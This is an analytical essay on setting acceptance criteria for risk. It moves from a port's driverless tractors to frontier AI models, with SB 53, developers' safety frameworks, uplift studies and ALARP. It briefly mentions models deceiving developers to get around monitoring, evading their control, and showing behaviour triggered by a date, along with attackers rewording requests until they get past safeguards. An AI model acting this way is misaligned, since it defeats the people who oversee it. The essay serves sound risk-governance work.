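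Before the tractors start work, the port should write down which early events would disprove the claim, so that nobody can later treat a warning as evidence of a safety margin. If the detector is late on 20 of 1,000 demands a year and the scanner misses 10, both should fail on the same demand only 0.2 times a year if their failures are unrelated. Two or more joint failures in a year would then have less than a 2% chance. Seeing them would be good reason to stop assuming independence, long before both sensors missed the same person. A year with no joint failures would prove little, since that is the most likely result if the failures are unrelated and still quite likely if they are moderately correlated.

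For similar reasons, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming "safety cases" as "risk cases". He thought that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find that it is. He endorsed the advice of two academics at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that people writing these cases should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where they are not.

### When the allowance is itself a guess

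The reviewer's 5% is open to the same criticism as the port's 1 in a million. A 1% allowance for error gives a total of 2 in a million, and a 20% allowance gives about 21 in a million. A reviewer who dislikes driverless tractors can pick the higher allowance, just as an employer can pick a low disproportion factor.

A fixed allowance can also make approval impossible. If a reviewer gives every argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, no single argument can support a figure below 1 in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that people could object to almost anything if tiny probabilities matter whenever the claimed disaster is big enough. It answers that this is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That answer does not help with particle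 accelerators, for which the claimed probabilities are tiny.

For most technologies, the reviewer can avoid this by treating the alternative in the same way. Suppose, as before, that human drivers would kill 0.03 people a year in the same yard. Even with the 5% allowance, driverless tractors with scanners would kill about 0.0012, or 25 times fewer. A reviewer who blocked them because the argument might be flawed would be choosing the more dangerous option. Even if the scanners never helped, the driverless tractors would kill 0.02 people a year, which is still fewer than human drivers would.

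No such comparison limits the damage when a single failure could kill a billion people. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one in a million chance of that deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. The first adds 1,000 expected deaths. They reply to the objection that doubt can never be eliminated by saying that it only has to become small compared with what is at stake, and that each independent argument reduces it.

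A reviewer who refuses approval should therefore name the suspected flaw, explain the size of the allowance, and state what evidence would reduce it. For example, the reviewer could say that the scanner and the detector may both fail in fog, and that the port could find out how often by staging 300 demands in fog. The objection that any argument can be wrong gives the port nothing specific to test, because it applies equally to the tractors, the human drivers and the fence.

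## Setting acceptance criteria for general-purpose AI models

The port's detector does one job, and a failure usually kills at most one person. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, write computer code, explain chemistry and carry out tasks online, and somebody could use one to help kill many people at once. To put such an event in a risk matrix, an assessor needs a severity column for it and an estimate of how often it will happen. The assessor can take a definition for the column from a Californian law, but the estimate is much harder to produce.

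### A severity column from California

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

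The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
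- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition determines which risks developers must assess and report. As a column in a matrix, it is very wide. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, as at the port, 51 injuries are equivalent to about 5 deaths. At an illustrative $3 million per death, $1 billion of damage is equivalent to about 333 deaths. So two accidents that only just qualify can differ in severity by a factor of 65. The column also has no upper limit, so it includes both 51 deaths and the death of everyone on Earth.

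Under the law's single-incident condition, a model could contribute to 1,000 deaths by helping with 100 separate poisonings that killed ten people each, and none of them would count as a catastrophe. An assessor who cares about the total would need another entry for harm that builds up over many incidents.

HSE's criterion for societal risk sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site. SB 53 covers events of almost the same size but sets no maximum frequency, and requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material".

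### Why the frequency is hard to estimate

A regulator that borrowed HSE's figure would first have to decide what counts as a site. In the hypothetical industry below, ten developers each run five models, and each model handles a billion conversations a day.

| The limit of 1 in 5,000 a year applies to | Catastrophes allowed across the industry | Allowance per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1.8 quadrillion |
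| Each developer | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 9 quadrillion |
| The whole industry | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 91 quadrillion |

Conversations may also be the wrong unit, because one attack might take thousands of them, and someone who stole a copy of a model could use it without the developer recording any conversations.

General-purpose AI models have no long accident record. If 50 models ran for three years without a catastrophe, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that each model's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 in 50. Supporting a claim of below 1 in 5,000 would take the same 50 models 300 years without a catastrophe.

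SB 53 should produce some evidence about near misses. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include some in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary. Like the port's late detections, these incidents could give early warning of a problem. But nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe, and calculating a rate from the total would also require a measure of how much the models are used.

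Misuse makes the problem harder because attackers, unlike fog at the port, adapt to safeguards. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request. If a safeguard stops 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the successful wording with others.

A model may also become more capable, even without retraining, once somebody gives it better tools or more computing time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' tests may use weaker tools and fewer attempts than real users will have. A test can therefore understate a model's abilities at release, and by more a year later.

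### What developers use instead

Most developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. A model would reach one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it sped up AI research so much that a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the speedup lasted for several months.

The argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test what a model does, whereas any estimate of how often it will cause a catastrophe spans a very broad range. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that argument but call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Two models that are equally good at biology would cross the same threshold, even if one is available only to 100 vetted laboratories and anybody can download the other. The downloadable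 model is far more likely to reach somebody who wants to start an epidemic.

Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as an internet search, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. The last two baselines can rise over time. If each release is 20% riskier than the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about six times as high.

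Comparing a model with competitors' models has some merit, because withholding it may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But every company can make the same argument, and then none has a reason to keep the stricter safeguards. Raman and colleagues add that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A dangerous downloadable model would therefore raise the baseline permanently. Developers can avoid this upward drift by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in a given year without any AI.

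A third approach is to describe the risk in words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, accepts a score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. It also accepts numerical ranges for probability and damage. A developer that uses words can comply without specifying whether "unlikely" means once in ten years or once in 10,000 years.

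### How much risk developers say they accept

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the first scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

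The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Scores for stating a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, were lower still. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. Several companies described the harm they wanted to avoid, but none combined it with a probability:

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Probability accepted |
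|---|---|---|
| xAI | Over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain attacks | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread losses from large-scale fraud | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

The percentages deserve some caution. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of the researchers, and the scoring required judgement. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. A company may also manage risk better or worse than its published framework suggests. The finding that probabilities are missing is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

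Some of the frameworks have since changed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but they report that version 3, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the companies' usual basis for accepting risk, although the frameworks they cited date from 2025. They also found that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires.

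### Putting numbers on the limits

One proposal is to state the limit directly, as a maximum probability for a given severity. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. If each AI developer chose its own limit, the total risk allowed would grow with every new company. A regulator could instead allow the whole industry, say, one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and give each of ten developers a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

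No developer could show by testing that it met such a limit. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would still be useful, because outsiders could see if a company later weakened it. A company that set a numerical limit would also have to explain how its safeguards are supposed to meet it. The danger is that people forget how rough the estimate behind the company's claim is and treat it as more precise than it is.

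Scenario-based risk models are a way of making that estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray, Barrett and others, who have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The analysts choose a scenario, divide it into steps, estimate how often it would succeed without AI, and then use test results to estimate how much a model changes each step. Here is an invented example for an attack that kills more than 50 people:

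- without the model: 10 attempts a year × 1 in 1,000 succeed = 0.01 a year
- with the model: 20 attempts a year × 3 in 1,000 succeed = 0.06 a year

The model adds 0.05 attacks a year. To bring the addition down to HSE's 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002, safeguards would have to prevent all but 1 in 250 of the extra attacks.

The 0.06 comes from multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate without AI and the model's effect on that rate. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of about seven, which gives a range from about 0.009 to 0.4. This range is too wide to prove that a model meets a limit, but it still shows that this model would be far over the limit without safeguards. The calculation also shows which estimates need improving, but it leaves out any attack that nobody thought of.

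Raman and colleagues propose thresholds that account for this kind of uncertainty. In an uplift study, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points, and 20 out of 100 people succeed with the model, compared with 15 out of 100 with only the internet. The measured increase is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 15 points. If the whole interval must lie below the threshold, the model fails until the developer runs a larger study, even though the measured increase is below 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 2 to 8 points, and the model would pass.

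They also suggest setting some thresholds well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway, and giving no credit for safeguards that users can defeat. This is sensible for downloadable models, whose users can remove the safeguards by further training. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, the same approach could prohibit a product whose safeguards work well, so the developer should have a chance to show that they work.

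### Extrapolating to rare outputs

A developer can estimate how often a model will produce a dangerous answer that never appeared in testing. The estimate starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular prompt produces a particular kind of output. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as one of the few measures proposed so far.

A language model writes in short fragments of text and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has seven fragments and each has a 10% chance, the answer has a chance of 1 in 10 million. The developer can calculate this without generating 10 million answers.

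The next step is to see how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Statisticians use the same approach, called extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. Suppose a developer finds this pattern:

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
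| 10 million (extrapolated) | 1 in 100 |

Testing 10,000 prompts would probably have produced no dangerous answer, yet the trend suggests that 10 million prompts would include one that draws a dangerous answer about once in 100 tries. This is a useful warning, and it takes far less testing than running all 10 million prompts.

The forecast is sensitive to the trend. If each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the highest probability by 5 instead of 10, the result would be 1 in 800. Multiplying by 20 would give about 1 in 12. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send, an assumption that fails when attackers search for unusual prompts. It would miss behaviour triggered by something absent from the sample, such as a particular date. Calculating the probability of one exact answer is easy, but calculating the probability that a model gives dangerous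 instructions is harder, because it can word them in countless ways.

Even a perfect forecast would cover only one step of the scenario, because someone must also act on the answer, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

### Applying ALARP to frontier models

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest using ALARP. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and conclude that the risk assessment must be rigorous and specific to the context. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer release a model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

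But the gross disproportion test also uses severity. If severity is infinite, any reduction in the risk is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is disproportionate. The test could not distinguish a measure that halves the risk from one that removes a millionth of it.

Putting a finite value on extinction helps only a little. At £2 million each, 8 billion deaths come to £16 quadrillion. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million is then worth £16 billion, and one that lowers it by 1 in a billion is worth £16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on the first and £160 million on the second. No test can show which of these two reductions a real measure is closer to, and the argument for either figure is far more likely than 1 in a million to contain an error.

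ALARP also applies only to risks below the unacceptable region, and nobody has agreed where that region starts for extinction. HSE did not design its existing criteria for this purpose, and they give limits that differ by a factor of 80 million. If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the accident's probability, so HSE's limit on individual risk to the public would put the threshold at 1 in 10,000 a year. Extending HSE's line for major hazard sites to 8 billion deaths puts it at 1 in 800 billion a year.

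ALARP is more useful for catastrophes of a limited size, because a developer can work backwards from the cost. Suppose a £10 million measure would halve the chance, over the next year, of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Those deaths are worth £2 billion at the illustrative value. With a factor of 10, the measure is required if

10 × ½ × *P* × £2 billion ≥ £10 million

so it is required if *P*, the chance of the attack without the measure, is at least 1 in 1,000. The developer no longer needs to know *P* exactly. If it has to prove its case, as a British employer does, it must adopt the measure unless it can show that *P* is below 1 in 1,000. A developer can also compare measures without knowing *P*. A £10 million measure that removes half of the risk is better than a £20 million one that removes a twentieth of the same risk.

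The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it profits from releasing the model and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The port starts in the same position, but British inspectors and courts can overrule it. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own thresholds and must then follow them. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if that revenue is above $500 million. Outside review could help, but Anthropic's reviews, among the firmest commitments Stelling and colleagues found, covered only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company could pass such a review and still accept far too much risk.

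The people exposed have not agreed to the risk either. The port's workers know about the tractors and are paid to be there, while a pandemic that began with a model's help could kill people who have never used a model. People living near a nuclear station do not individually consent to it, and governments set limits on their behalf. The same approach could work for AI if somebody did set the limits. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks. Nearly every company scored 0% for seeking outside advice or public input on its own risk tolerance. A national limit would also leave out people abroad who bear the same risk.

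ALARP normally starts from good practice, which is unsettled for general-purpose AI models. Feakins and colleagues compare developers' safety levels to safety integrity levels, but point out that recognised standards usually support the latter. Copying what most developers do would set a low standard. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

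Even without a standard, a developer can ask what more it could do to reduce risk and why it has not done it. Feakins and colleagues would have the developer first try to remove the hazard, for example by leaving information about weapons out of the training data. Where that is impossible, the developer would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk. They want the safety case to cover these decisions from the start of development. They think most safety cases proposed for frontier models instead concentrate on tests of the finished model, and that such tests alone do not show it is safe.

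Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, because engineers designed these cases for mature systems and because a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks. A developer can partly address this by giving the case an expiry date and listing the events that would end it sooner, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable or a successful attack on its safeguards. That would limit how long an outdated argument stays in force, but it would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to list.
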